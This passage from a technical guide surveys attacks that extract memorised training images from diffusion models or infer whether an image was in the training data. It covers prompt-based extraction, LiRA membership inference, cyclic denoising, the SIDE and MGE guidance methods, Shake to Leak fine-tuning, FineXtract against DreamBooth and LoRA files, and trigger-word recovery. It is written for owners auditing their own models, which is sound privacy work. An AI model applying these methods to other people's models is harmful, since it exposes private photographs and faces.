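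In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions or noise estimates. Guessing that many training pictures came from shopping sites, they collected 108 product phrases from such sites, such as "unisex t-shirt", and added simple descriptions like "floral" or "blue". They traced 67 templates from only 11,400 generated pictures, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop.

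They accepted partial copies and judged them by eye, a looser standard than Carlini and colleagues used, so their 67 templates are not comparable with that team's 94 near-exact images. A separate study with 70 volunteers supported their judgements. They also tried 35 short prompts that real users had typed into Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, each containing one of the phrases. Fifteen produced template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. People can evidently get copies without looking for them, at least when their prompt names a product that shops photograph in bulk.

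Keeping captions secret gives an owner limited protection if an outsider can guess the kind of picture in the collection. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about medical images, whose captions might follow a common format. Part of a caption can also be enough, since they recovered a near-perfect copy of one portrait by entering only the woman's name from its longer training caption.

### Newer models

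Few tests cover the successors to Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022. Most of these tests reuse the 500 prompts that Webster collected from v1.4 and score the outputs with SSCD, a similarity measure based on a network trained to recognise altered copies. A score near 1 means a copy, and unrelated pictures score about 0.07. Researchers usually count a picture as memorised if it scores above 0.5 or 0.7.

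*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 32 of the 500 prompts scored above 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports 39 at the same cut-off. The selected prompts averaged about 0.34 in both papers, so few of them can have reached 0.5. This is good evidence that the old prompts have mostly stopped working, but weak evidence about Stable Diffusion 3 as a whole, because nobody chose the prompts with its training data in mind.

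The 500 prompts are also a flawed test of the model they came from. Kim and No point out that some prompts reproduce an image only from particular starting noise, and that others produce a match for a training image other than the intended one. Only 86 of the 500 reliably produce a near-identical copy of the intended image.

Yarkoni and colleagues tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell and Midjourney v6.1. They got recognisable template copies from all three, though to a lesser extent than from older models, and they give examples rather than a rate. They also saw fainter traces with Stable Diffusion 3.5. For example, a prompt for a beach towel no longer reproduced the shop's photograph but still produced a person in the same distinctive pose, which they could recognise only because they already knew the photograph from the older model.

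Evidence on closed services is even patchier. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) includes ten images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, with captions from a public web dataset. *MMDT* (2025), a safety benchmark, compares open models with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Every model tested except DALL-E 2 reproduced a famous painting of the American Declaration of Independence. *MMDT* ranks Stable Diffusion v2 as the worst for memorisation, whereas Webster found far fewer copies in it than in version 1. The results probably differ because Webster counted close pixel matches, while *MMDT* also measured the copying of concepts, which it found to be much stronger than the copying of pixels.

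None of these tests is a full generate-and-filter run on a current model. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and in November Lian and colleagues still left such a study of newer designs to future work. The tests also don't cover Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba, and both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6 have successors. Newer models may well copy less, since their developers filter duplicates more thoroughly, but the published tests don't show how much less. An owner who trains a model on a small private collection also loses much of whatever protection the original model got from its huge, carefully filtered training set.

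### What a clean result covers

Suppose the owner of 2,000 private photographs generates 500 pictures from each caption, a million in all, and finds no copies. For any one caption, the owner can then be 95 per cent confident that the model produces copies less than about 0.6 per cent of the time. This limit doesn't apply to prompts the owner didn't try, so the owner should also test shortened captions, names and generic descriptions of what the collection shows.

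A model can also pass a prompt test because of how the system handles prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every prompt to the same length by repeating the end-of-text marker. When Kim and No replaced these repeats with exclamation marks and reran the same memorised prompts, the average SSCD similarity to the original memorised output fell to 0.14. They had not changed the weights, so the model still retained the images, and anyone with the model file could restore the original markers. *You Don't Need All That Attention* acknowledges the same limit for every defence that acts only during generation.

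Refusals cause a similar problem on closed services. *MMDT* found that DALL-E models sometimes declined prompts with celebrities' names. If a tester counts a refusal as "no copy", the result reflects the service's filter and doesn't show whether the model can reproduce a training image.

The owner has a large advantage over an attacker because someone who holds the training images can compare every output with them directly, without waiting for ten matching copies. Yarkoni and colleagues found some training images that appeared fewer than ten times, including some that appeared once.

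A fixed distance threshold also catches look-alikes, such as the blue skies in CIFAR-10, so Carlini and colleagues divided each generated image's distance to its nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest. One generated blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest match but about as close to many other skies, which gives a ratio near 2. A true copy was 0.07 from its nearest match and more than 0.2 from almost everything else, for a ratio of about 0.7 or less. The method can miss a copy of a training picture that has dozens of near-duplicates, because they pull the average down, so the owner should group near-duplicates first. Template copies need a further check, either by eye or by masking the part that varies.

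The owner can also measure how sensitive the test is by adding a few harmless pictures to the collection before training, each repeated perhaps 50 times with its own caption. If prompting the trained model with those captions doesn't reproduce the pictures, then finding no copies of the private photographs is very weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized them.

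## Testing a model with its sampler or weights in hand

Prompt tests don't cover attacks that require control of the denoising process or access to the model file, and they don't work on models that take no prompt. The owner has the model file and the training images, so they can run every test in this section before deciding what access to give others.

### A million pictures from small models

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models without captions, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They generated 65,536 images from each model, just over a million in total, and found the nearest training image to each one. This method requires the training set, so they don't call it an attack. But it shows a model's owner how much training data the model reproduces for anyone who samples from it often enough.

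Plain pixel distance could not pick out the copies. In the Stable Diffusion test, the researchers could compare each output with the one training image that belonged to its caption. Here each output had thousands of chances to fall close to some training image by accident. Two other similarity measures, SSIM and CLIP, failed as well. The researchers therefore used the ratio described in the previous section, here called r:

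r = ℓ(x̂, x) / (0.5 · average of ℓ(x̂, y) over the 50 training images y nearest to x̂)

The highest possible value of r is 2, which means the best match is no closer than the other 49. At r = 1, the best match is half as far away as the average, and at r = 0.5, it is a quarter as far. The choice of 0.5 and 50 hardly affected the results.

By this measure they found 1,280 distinct training images, or about 2.5 per cent of CIFAR-10. Much of that total comes from using 16 models. The two published diffusion models that they compared with GANs yielded only 301 and 232 images from about as many generated pictures. Those two had trained on all 50,000 images, while each of the 16 had trained on only 25,000, and smaller collections are easier to memorise. Sharma and Martiniani add that models trained on different subsets memorise different images. If an owner releases several versions of a model,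 each trained on a different part of an archive, the total number of leaked images will probably grow with each release.

### Membership inference from the loss

Training lowers the loss on the training images, so a low loss on a candidate image suggests that it was one of them. The simplest membership test classifies an image as a training image if its loss is below a fixed cut-off. This test predictably flags easy images that were not in the training set, such as plain skies, and misses difficult images that were.

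The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, compares each image with its own expected loss instead. The tester trains a set of comparison models, called shadow models, on random halves of the data, so about half of them have seen any given image. For that image, the tester fits one normal distribution to the losses of the models that saw it and another to the losses of those that didn't. The tester then measures the loss of the model under test and declares the image a member if

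P(loss | seen) > P(loss | not seen)

Suppose that shadow models have a loss of about 0.030 on a cluttered photograph if they were trained on it and about 0.050 if they weren't. A model with a loss of 0.032 on the photograph was probably trained on it, but a test that always required a loss below 0.020 would miss this.

A diffusion model has a different loss at every noise level, so the tester must also choose which level to measure. Nasr and colleagues tried all 1,000 time steps on CIFAR-10, with 16 shadow models. Steps 50 to 300 worked best, because separating the noise from the picture is easy for any model when there is less noise and impossible when there is more. At step 100 the attack found 71 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The same attack finds fewer than 20 per cent of the training images of a good image classifier.

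The loss also varies with the random noise that the tester adds. Averaging the loss over 20 draws of noise, and over each picture and its mirror image, raised the share of training images that the attack found from 7 to 44 per cent, with 0.1 per cent of images outside the training set wrongly flagged.

A positive result is less reliable when the training images are hidden among more candidates. If 100 of 1,000 candidate photographs were in the training set, a test that catches 71 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms gives 71 correct hits and 9 wrong ones. If the same 100 are among 10,000 candidates, the 99 wrong hits outnumber the 71 correct ones. In that case, the stricter setting gives 44 correct hits and about 10 wrong ones. An insurer who already has some reason to suspect that a particular patient is in the training set can therefore rely more on a positive result than someone who searches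 a large collection of faces.

The attacker needs to choose a picture and a noise level and see the network's noise estimate for them, which an ordinary prompt box doesn't allow. The attacker also needs similar pictures and enough computing power to train the shadow models. Sixteen extra training runs are affordable for models of this size, but training a large commercial model even once costs millions of dollars. The owner of a small archive should assume that a determined attacker with the model file and comparable images could carry out the attack.

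Nasr and colleagues also used the loss to reconstruct pictures from fragments. They blacked out the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture and had the model fill it in 5,000 times. They scored each attempt by dividing the model's loss on it by the loss of a shadow model that had never seen the picture, and kept the ten attempts that scored most like training data. Across 100 pictures, the results were much closer to the original when the model had trained on it. Someone with a cropped copy of a private photograph could use this method to try to recover the part the owner cut off.

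### Made-up labels for models without prompts

Models that take no captions or labels have a reputation for being safe, since an attacker has nothing to steer them with. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) get around this by making up labels from the model's own output. For small models, the method has four steps:

1. Generate a large batch of pictures from the model.
2. Summarise each picture with a ready-made feature network and sort the summaries into 100 clusters. Discard any cluster whose members are not much alike.
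3. Add varying amounts of noise to the generated pictures, and train a classifier to recognise from a noisy picture which cluster it belongs to.
4. Generate new pictures. For each one, pick a cluster c at random and push every denoising step towards it.

The push is ordinary guidance, with the cluster taking the place of a caption:

f(xₜ, t) − λ · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

Here f is the network's noise estimate and p(c | xₜ) is the probability the classifier gives to the cluster. The gradient, ∇, is the change to the noisy picture that would raise this probability fastest, and λ sets the strength of that change. A cluster of near-identical pictures is often a sign of memorisation, and is a much narrower target than a label such as "cat".

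The published results are percentages of the pictures generated. The table converts them into counts of distinct training images with a close match, because some of those counts are small. "Ordinary guidance" means guidance by a standard classifier that was not trained on noisy pictures.

| Training set | Pictures generated | No guidance | Ordinary guidance | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 42 | 64 | 76 |
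| CelebA-HQ-FI (faces) | 51,200 | about 20 | about 42 | about 76 |
| CelebA, 25,000 faces | 50,000 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| CelebA, full set | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| ImageNet (mixed photographs) | 2,560 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LAION-5B (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 512,000 | 0 | about 15 | about 31 |

SIDE did best every time, but two of the six results rest on about one image. The CIFAR-10 counts also use a looser standard than the one Nasr and colleagues set. The closest band in that test runs from r = 1.35 to 1.4, so the best match can be about two thirds as far away as the average neighbour. Read literally, the band also excludes closer copies. The models had also trained for a very long time. The CIFAR-10 model made about 2,048 passes over the collection. After about that many passes, Favero and colleagues found copies in 1 per cent of a much larger model's output.

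Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why labels increase memorisation. It shows that a model of one cluster produces output closer to that cluster's training images than a model of the whole collection does. The proof assumes unlimited training images and a model that matches the cluster's true distribution exactly. Such a model could produce only new images and still count as memorising more. The theorem explains well why steering a model towards a cluster brings its output closer to that cluster's images, but the evidence for copying comes from the experiments.

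They describe an attacker with full access to the weights. Their method needs less than that for small models, because the classifier is a separate network and the attacker only has to add its term at each denoising step. Access to a sampler that allows this would be enough. The attacker does need the weights for Stable Diffusion, where they replaced the classifier with a LoRA, a small add-on file of weight changes trained on the generated pictures and their cluster labels.

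*SIDE*, a 2024 preprint by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also describes a version that uses only prompts. It starts with 50 prompts, scores the resulting pictures with a cluster classifier, and generates new prompts from the best ones, for up to 40,000 queries. The reported rate of distinct close matches rises from 0.001 to 0.010 per cent, but these figures are hard to interpret. After the first 500 queries, 0.001 per cent would be a two-hundredth of an image. The text also describes a search of 50 rounds, while the results run to 800. This is weak evidence that steering works through prompts alone, and the preprint itself notes that such an attack is difficult in practice.

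### Noising and denoising until the image settles

Cyclic denoising, which Sharma and Martiniani used to recover the furnished rooms described earlier, needs no classifier, caption or gradient. The tester starts with any picture or pure noise, adds noise, denoises it fully, and uses the result as the input for the next cycle. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how far up the noise scale each cycle goes. The researchers ran 10,000 cycles at a time and recorded how similar each result was to the previous one.

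Repeatedly adding noise to an ordinary picture and removing it soon turns the picture into something else, because many pictures fit the noised version equally well. A memorised picture tends to come back. Suppose an ordinary picture has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each cycle and a memorised one has a 99.9 per cent chance. The ordinary picture will last two cycles on average and the memorised one a thousand. A picture that stays nearly the same over many cycles is therefore worth checking, even if the model would almost never produce it from fresh noise.

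The choice of γ determines which images appear. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, values from 0.1 to 0.4 produced blank frames or drifting stripes. Moderate values produced brand logos and a photo-hosting site's placeholder for missing pictures. Values of roughly 0.7 to 0.86 produced product photographs and the furnished rooms, one of which persisted for more than 2,000 cycles. Close to 1, each cycle erased almost everything and effectively generated a new image. The same pictures came back from different starting points, which suggests they are a property of the model. Since blank frames also persist, stability alone doesn't prove memorisation. The researchers confirmed their finds with reverse image searches, and an owner could compare the images with the collection.

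They also ran the method on a small CIFAR-10 model. At γ = 0.39 it settled on a car, then jumped to the car's mirror image and stayed there for a while before moving on. The car matched a picture that Nasr and colleagues had extracted from other models. The mirror image probably appeared because training included flipped copies.

A test on five images that earlier work had shown Stable Diffusion to have memorised gives an idea of how much the method misses. The researchers used captions to generate each image, then removed the caption and continued for another 1,000 cycles, with five runs per image. Two of the images persisted in four of the five runs, one persisted in a single run, and two never persisted. A guess at a famous album cover, which produced the general scene without settling on an exact copy, broke down fastest. So a picture that persists without its caption is a strong candidate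 for memorisation, but a model can also memorise a picture that doesn't persist at that noise level.

Sharma and Martiniani don't say how many images they recovered in total and did not measure what share of the memorised images a sweep finds, so it is hard to rank their method against the others by yield. The method needs little compute, though. A run of 10,000 cycles on ten starting pictures took about eight hours on one graphics card at γ = 0.7, and all the experiments together used less than 1,000 hours.

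The method does not work on services that only return finished pictures from a prompt. An image editor with a strength slider comes closer to what the method needs, since a user could upload each result and process it again at the same strength. The paper does not test this. It would take thousands of requests, and the editor would have to accept an empty prompt and repeated compression of the picture. An owner who plans to offer such a slider could test the method on their own service first.

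### Steering with a membership test

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, combine extraction with membership inference. They push each denoising step towards pictures that a membership test would accept. Their test needs no shadow models:

e = f(x, 0)

R(x) = ‖e − f(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · e, t)‖

The network first estimates the noise, e, in the clean picture x. The program then mixes e into the picture as though it were real noise, and the network estimates the noise again. The two estimates tend to agree more closely on training images, so a small difference between them, R, suggests membership. On a CIFAR-10 model, this test found 24.7 per cent of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That is far below the 71 per cent from the likelihood-ratio attack on other CIFAR-10 models, but the test needs only two passes through the network.

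A yes-or-no test gives no direction to move in, so the researchers replace it with a smooth score between 0 and 1:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((R(x) − τ) / φ))

τ is the cut-off and φ controls how sharply the score changes around it. At a guided step, the program makes a one-step estimate x̂ of the finished picture and replaces the noise estimate with

f(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log P(x̂)

where s is the strength and the gradient is again taken with respect to the noisy picture. Calculating it means tracing the score back through the whole network, which is why the standard version requires the weights.

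Steering towards a high membership score can also produce pictures that score well without being training images. The first attempts had high scores but poor detail. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over four altered versions of x̂, with changed colours, a different size, a shift and a patch cut out. A false match is unlikely to score well in all four. On CIFAR-10, they recovered 141 training images this way, up from 18. To save time, they guided only 12 of the 100 denoising steps, and halfway through they copied each unfinished picture four times and completed the copies with different noise.

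The next table gives the number of distinct training images recovered. Each run generated 131,072 images, or 250,000 for Stable Diffusion. ADM and EDM are two diffusion model designs. The unguided runs used either DDPM, the original slow sampler, or DDIM, a faster one that adds no new noise during sampling.

| Model and training set | MGE | Unguided, DDPM | Unguided, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, CIFAR-10 | 141 | 55 | 26 |
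| ADM, CIFAR-100 | 358 | 129 | 52 |
| ADM, Tiny-ImageNet | 163 | 41 | 24 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 22 | 17 |
| EDM, AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 123 | 17 | 27 |
| EDM, FFHQ (human faces) | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 27 | 7 | 5 |

For most of the small models, a match needed an r below 0.9, and a person checked it. For the animal and human faces, the researchers raised the cut-off to 1.3 because closer matches were rare. The rows for faces are fair comparisons between methods, but their counts include looser resemblances.

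The Stable Diffusion runs used the captions of the 500 most duplicated images in a large part of the model's training data, so the method does depend on captions in these runs. Unguided sampling recovered at most 7 images, or 1.4 per hundred captions. That is not far below Imagen's rate in the earlier test, which supports the suspicion that the choice of captions explains much of the gap between the two models.

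The gain on CIFAR-10 is hard to judge from the table alone. When Mei and colleagues set s to zero and changed nothing else, they recovered 6 images. Guidance made a large difference within their set-up, but without it the set-up did much worse than the plain samplers. An attacker would compare MGE's 141 images with the 55 from plain sampling, about two and a half times as many. MGE's run took about three hours, compared with more than eleven for DDPM and a little over one for DDIM. At the same rate, DDIM would have found fewer than 70 images in three hours.

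The best result also depends on exact settings. The method found 70 images with s at 60, 141 at 70 and 58 at 80. Changing the number of copies from four to two or eight also cut the yield by more than half. The researchers could tell which settings worked because they could check the results against the training set. An attacker without it would have to guess, and might find little more than unguided sampling does. An owner who runs the test can tune it on their own collection. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the high yields, as three CIFAR-100 runs with different random numbers found 358, 346 and 351 images.

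Counting distinct images can hide how often a model copies. When the researchers replaced the one-step estimate x̂ with a more accurate one, the model produced nearly 13,900 copies, more than a tenth of its output, but they were all of the same 15 to 18 images. For an owner who wants to know how many people are at risk, the distinct count matters more. It also grows more slowly than the number of attempts, because the easiest images keep coming back. If training image i appears with probability pᵢ each time, N attempts recover on average

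Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

distinct images. In Mei and colleagues' tests, eight times as many attempts found about five times as many images. Two percentages from runs of different lengths therefore do not compare directly.

An appendix tests whether the attack still works without tracing the score back through the weights. The program nudges the picture in a random direction u, by a small amount μ each way, and compares the scores:

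∇g(x) ≈ average of [g(x + μu) − g(x − μu)] / (2μ) · u

where g is the quantity that the attack tries to raise. Averaged over enough directions, this approximates the gradient. The version recovered 118 of the 141 images, or 84 per cent, at a little over half the speed. It still needs the membership score for many altered pictures, and therefore the network's noise estimates, as well as control over the denoising steps. The paper is explicit that this is not an attack on an ordinary image service. Withholding the file does little against it if the service exposes noise estimates and lets users intervene in the denoising, but a service that returns only finished pictures would block it.

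### Further training that brings out old images

In *Shake to Leak*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that some kinds of fine-tuning can make a model more likely to reveal its original training data, although people often expect fine-tuning to make it forget that data. Their attacker picks a target, such as photographs of one celebrity, prompts the model for pictures of that person, and fine-tunes the model on those pictures. The attacker then runs the usual extraction and membership tests on the fine-tuned model.

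They tried this on Stable Diffusion v1.1 with 40 celebrities, treating the celebrities' photographs as private. Before fine-tuning, the extraction test recovered almost no training images. After fine-tuning with the best combination of methods, it recovered an average of 15.8 per celebrity. When the attacker also had a handful of images known to come from the original training data, the average rose to 44.8. Fine-tuning also raised the membership test's AUC by up to 5.4 percentage points. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training data.

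In the basic version, the model generates all the pictures used for fine-tuning, so any information about the originals that appears afterwards must already have been in the weights. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a broad collection has not fully fitted any one subject, and that more training on one subject makes it overfit. This would explain why the choice of pictures mattered for large models. In models 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Stable Diffusion, even random changes to the weights could increase leakage.

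The average of 15.8 images for each of 40 celebrities gives a surprisingly high total of about 630, nearly seven times the 94 that Nasr and colleagues extracted from a later version. The criteria were also stricter, since a match had to be within a distance of 0.1 instead of 0.15 and the image could have at most ten near-duplicates. A focused search might well find more images than a broad one, but a result this far above the others needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on the exact number.

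An attacker can fine-tune the model on its own output by using the model file, or through a hosted service that lets customers fine-tune the model on uploaded pictures. An owner who offers fine-tuning therefore gives customers more than query access, even without sharing the file. A test before release should include this kind of fine-tuning, especially for subjects that appear in many of the private pictures.

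### Yield by level of access

The methods differ in their targets, match rules and numbers of attempts, so the last column of this table is not a ranking.

| Method | Access needed | Knowledge assumed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-filter, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Query | Captions of duplicated images | 94 images from 175 million pictures |
| Unguided sampling, one CIFAR-10 model | Query | Training set, to recognise copies | 232 or 301 images from a million pictures |
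| Likelihood-ratio attack, CIFAR-10 | Noise estimates for chosen pictures | The candidate image and similar pictures | 71% of members at 1% false alarms |
| Cyclic denoising, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Sampler | None | Rooms, products and logos, with no total |
| SIDE, CIFAR-10 | Sampler with added guidance | None | 76 images from 10,000 pictures, loosely matched |
| MGE without tracing gradients, CIFAR-10 | Sampler with noise estimates | None | 118 images from 131,072 pictures |
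| MGE, CIFAR-10 | Weights | None | 141 images from 131,072 pictures |
| MGE, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Weights | Captions of duplicated images | 27 images from 250,000 pictures |
| SIDE, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Weights | None | About 31 images from 512,000 pictures |
| Shake to Leak, Stable Diffusion v1.1 | Weights or a fine-tuning service | A name or other keyword | 15.8 images per celebrity |

The cleanest comparison comes from Mei and colleagues, who used the same CIFAR-10 model and the same number of pictures throughout. Unguided sampling found 55 images, guidance with estimated gradients found 118, and guidance with the weights found 141. Most of the gain came from controlling the denoising process, and having the weights then raised the count by about a fifth. On Stable Diffusion, unguided sampling found 7 images and full access found 27. These are gains of two to four times, less than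 the terms "black-box" and "white-box" might suggest. Deeper access makes a bigger difference to what an attacker needs to know, because they can search for copies without any captions and test whether any photograph they already hold was in the training set.

These Stable Diffusion results all come from versions 1.1 to 1.5, which date from 2022, and most of the other models generate pictures of 128 pixels or less per side. The techniques should also work on newer models, because any model that learns by removing noise has a loss to measure and can noise and denoise a picture repeatedly. The yields, however, vary between models. MGE recovered about one image per 900 pictures from the CIFAR-10 model but only one per 9,000 from Stable Diffusion, even with the most favourable captions. Newer models train on larger and better-filtered collections, which should lower the yield further, but their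 larger networks could raise it. Nobody can calculate from a CIFAR-10 result how many images an attacker would extract from FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

The small tests are a better guide to a private model trained from scratch. A model trained for 2,000 passes over 50,000 pictures is much more like the CIFAR-10 model in *SIDE* than like a commercial image generator, although larger pictures are harder to memorise. Its owner should take the CIFAR-10 figures seriously and run the same attacks on it, starting with the membership test because that affects the most images.

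## Testing a model fine-tuned on a few private images

Someone with only a handful of private pictures usually downloads a public model and fine-tunes it at home, rather than training one from scratch, until it can draw a particular dog, face or house style. They may then share the resulting file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites a count of more than 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a website for sharing such files. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, cite another study, which flagged 33,804 of 221,304 models there as targeting real people. The pictures at risk here are the ones the owner added, whereas *Shake to Leak* used fine-tuning to extract a public model's original training images.

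### How a few pictures change a model

DreamBooth, as *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) describes it, teaches a public model a new subject from three to five pictures. The user gives them a caption with a made-up trigger word, such as "a photo of xqv dog", and training minimises

L = ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖² + m · ‖ε′ − f(yₛ, s, c′)‖²

The first term is the usual loss on a private picture x with its caption c. The second is the same loss on a picture y of another dog, with the plain caption c′ "a photo of a dog". This second term stops the model from drawing every dog as the owner's dog, and m sets its weight.

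In its original form, DreamBooth changes most of the model's weights. LoRA leaves each public weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the narrow dimension they share is called the rank. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 numbers, while B and A together have 24,576 at a rank of 16. Many people combine LoRA with DreamBooth's captions. "Full fine-tuning" below means DreamBooth without LoRA.

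A LoRA file is small but has room for a few pictures. The LoRAs that Yao (2024) tested in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* have 1.6 million numbers each, and Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture to about 16,000 numbers.

A typical fine-tuning recipe also shows the model each picture 200 times, using one picture per step. The earlier yardstick for models trained from scratch doesn't apply well to a model that can already generate images and changes only slightly at each step, so the owner has to test the fine-tuned model itself.

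### FineXtract

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces FineXtract, an attack designed for this case. The attacker downloads the fine-tuned model and the public model it came from. The owner has to name the public model for the fine-tuned file to be usable. By default, the attacker also knows the training caption.

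The method treats the fine-tuned model as a blend of the public model and the private images:

p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

Here p is the probability that the public model gives to a picture, p′ is the fine-tuned model's, and q describes the private images alone. λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the length of fine-tuning. A noise estimate is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, and taking logs turns the product into a sum. The fine-tuned network's estimate f′ is therefore roughly a weighted average of the public network's estimate f and the estimate that a model of the private images would give. Solving for the latter gives

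f_q = f′ + (w − 1) · (f′ − f), where w = 1/λ

Suppose λ is one third, so w is 3. If the public model estimates the noise at one pixel as 0.2 and the fine-tuned model estimates it as 0.3, fine-tuning on the private images raised the estimate by 0.1. FineXtract adds twice that difference to 0.3 and uses 0.5 as its estimate.

With a caption c, the formula becomes

f_q ≈ f′(xₜ, t, c) + (w − 1) · (f′(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t)) + k · f(xₜ, t)

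Ordinary guidance compares the fine-tuned model's estimates with and without a caption. FineXtract compares the fine-tuned model's estimate with the public model's, so each denoising step moves towards what the fine-tuning added. The derivation implies that k can't be negative, but −0.02 worked best in practice, so the blend is only an approximation.

The attacker then generates 50 pictures for every training image and measures the similarity of each pair of generated pictures with SSCD, the copy-detection score used in earlier tests. The attacker groups pictures that are all similar to one another, raising the required similarity until the number of groups equals the number of training images. The most typical picture in each group becomes a candidate. The attacker therefore needs to know or guess how many images the owner used.

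### How much it recovered

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on paintings by 20 artists (ten each) and photographs of 30 objects (four to six each). They also attacked ten models from the sharing site Hugging Face whose training images were public. A candidate counted as a strict match if its SSCD score with a training image was above 0.7, and as a loose match if it was above 0.6. The table gives the share of training images recovered, with the strict figure first. All three methods used the same clustering and number of pictures.

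| Fine-tuning and images | Plain prompt | Ordinary guidance | FineXtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, objects | 3% / 11% | 15% / 36% | 25% / 45% |
| Full, paintings | 0% / 1% | 3% / 11% | 6% / 22% |
| Full, Hugging Face | 0% / 0% | 4% / 20% | 13% / 38% |
| LoRA, objects | 0% / 2% | 1% / 5% | 4% / 18% |
| LoRA, paintings | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 1% / 5% |
| LoRA, Hugging Face | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% | 2% / 11% |

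The paper's summary gives a yield of about 20 per cent in most cases, which is much closer to the rate for loose matches than for strict ones. LoRA leaked far less than full fine-tuning. The rates for objects were higher, perhaps partly because two photographs of the same object, such as a backpack, already look alike. The tests left out DreamBooth's second loss term, so fine-tuning with it may leak more or less.

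Ordinary guidance needs only prompts, so someone who knows the caption and uses a hosted model with a similar guidance strength could recover about 15 per cent of the object photographs without having the model file. Having both models raised this to 25 per cent.

Extraction became less successful as the number of training images grew. In a smaller test with 40 paintings and full fine-tuning, FineXtract found 14 loose matches in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 10 in the larger SDXL.

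Without the caption, the attacker's matches fell from 14 to none. But part of the caption can be recovered from the weights. In the simplest case, each fine-tuning update to a layer that takes the caption as input is a multiple of the caption's vector, so the attacker can search for words whose vectors produce the largest output when multiplied by the change in weights. For a model trained with "art style of Fauvism henri matisse", a search of about two minutes returned "henri paintings matisse". With captions recovered this way, the count rose to 6 of 40. The search worked poorly on very long captions.

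### Finding the subject without the trigger word

An owner might share a LoRA file but keep the trigger word secret. Yao tested an attack by someone who has the file, the public model and the fine-tuning recipe, but no captions. The attacker also needs a public collection of similar pictures, such as celebrity faces if the private pictures show a face.

The attacker first fine-tunes LoRAs on many public faces, one person at a time, and trains an encoder on these LoRAs. The encoder takes in a LoRA's matrices and outputs a list of vectors that replaces the caption in the image model's input. Training adjusts the encoder until the image model can use those vectors to remove noise from pictures of the person the LoRA was fine-tuned on. To save time, the attacker trains the encoder on the LoRA after every fine-tuning step, not just the last. The attacker then feeds the private LoRA into the encoder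 and uses the output to generate a picture.

The encoder was trained on 5,000 people. For people outside that group, a face-recognition network correctly identified 99 per cent of the reconstructed faces, the same rate as for pictures made with the real trigger word. Two older attacks, which search for inputs that would have produced the same change in weights, never got above about 3 per cent.

Yao counts a reconstruction as successful if it shows the same person, even in a different pose and setting. This standard is looser than the one used for training-data extraction, and the results mainly show that a face can be recovered without the trigger word. The encoder is also tied to a particular kind of LoRA. Its input layers fit matrices of fixed sizes, it requires the number of fine-tuning steps, and the test files were made the same way as the training files. An attacker examining arbitrary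 files from a sharing site would probably have to train several encoders.

The method of Qiu and colleagues, designed for moderators of sharing sites, needs neither similar pictures nor an encoder. It starts from the directions in which the LoRA reacts most strongly to text, scores words by how well they line up with these directions, and combines the best ones into prompts. It generates pictures only for a shortlist of prompts, then picks one whose pictures are consistent and clearly different from the public model's. For one invented person, the search recovered both trigger words. For real people, the average distance between the generated pictures and the true subject was 0.08 (zero is a perfect match), compared with 0.40 for the best rival method that also had no hints. An attacker could plausibly use the recovered prompt as FineXtract's caption, though neither paper tests this combination.

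### Counting the training images

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) infer the number of training images from a model's LoRA weights. They noticed that models overfit small training sets faster, which leaves larger corrections in those weights. Their method, DSiRe, summarises each LoRA matrix by its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. For each layer, it finds the most similar matrix among LoRAs with known training-set sizes, then predicts the size matched by the most layers.

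| Possible sizes | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 images | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images | 92% | 42 images |

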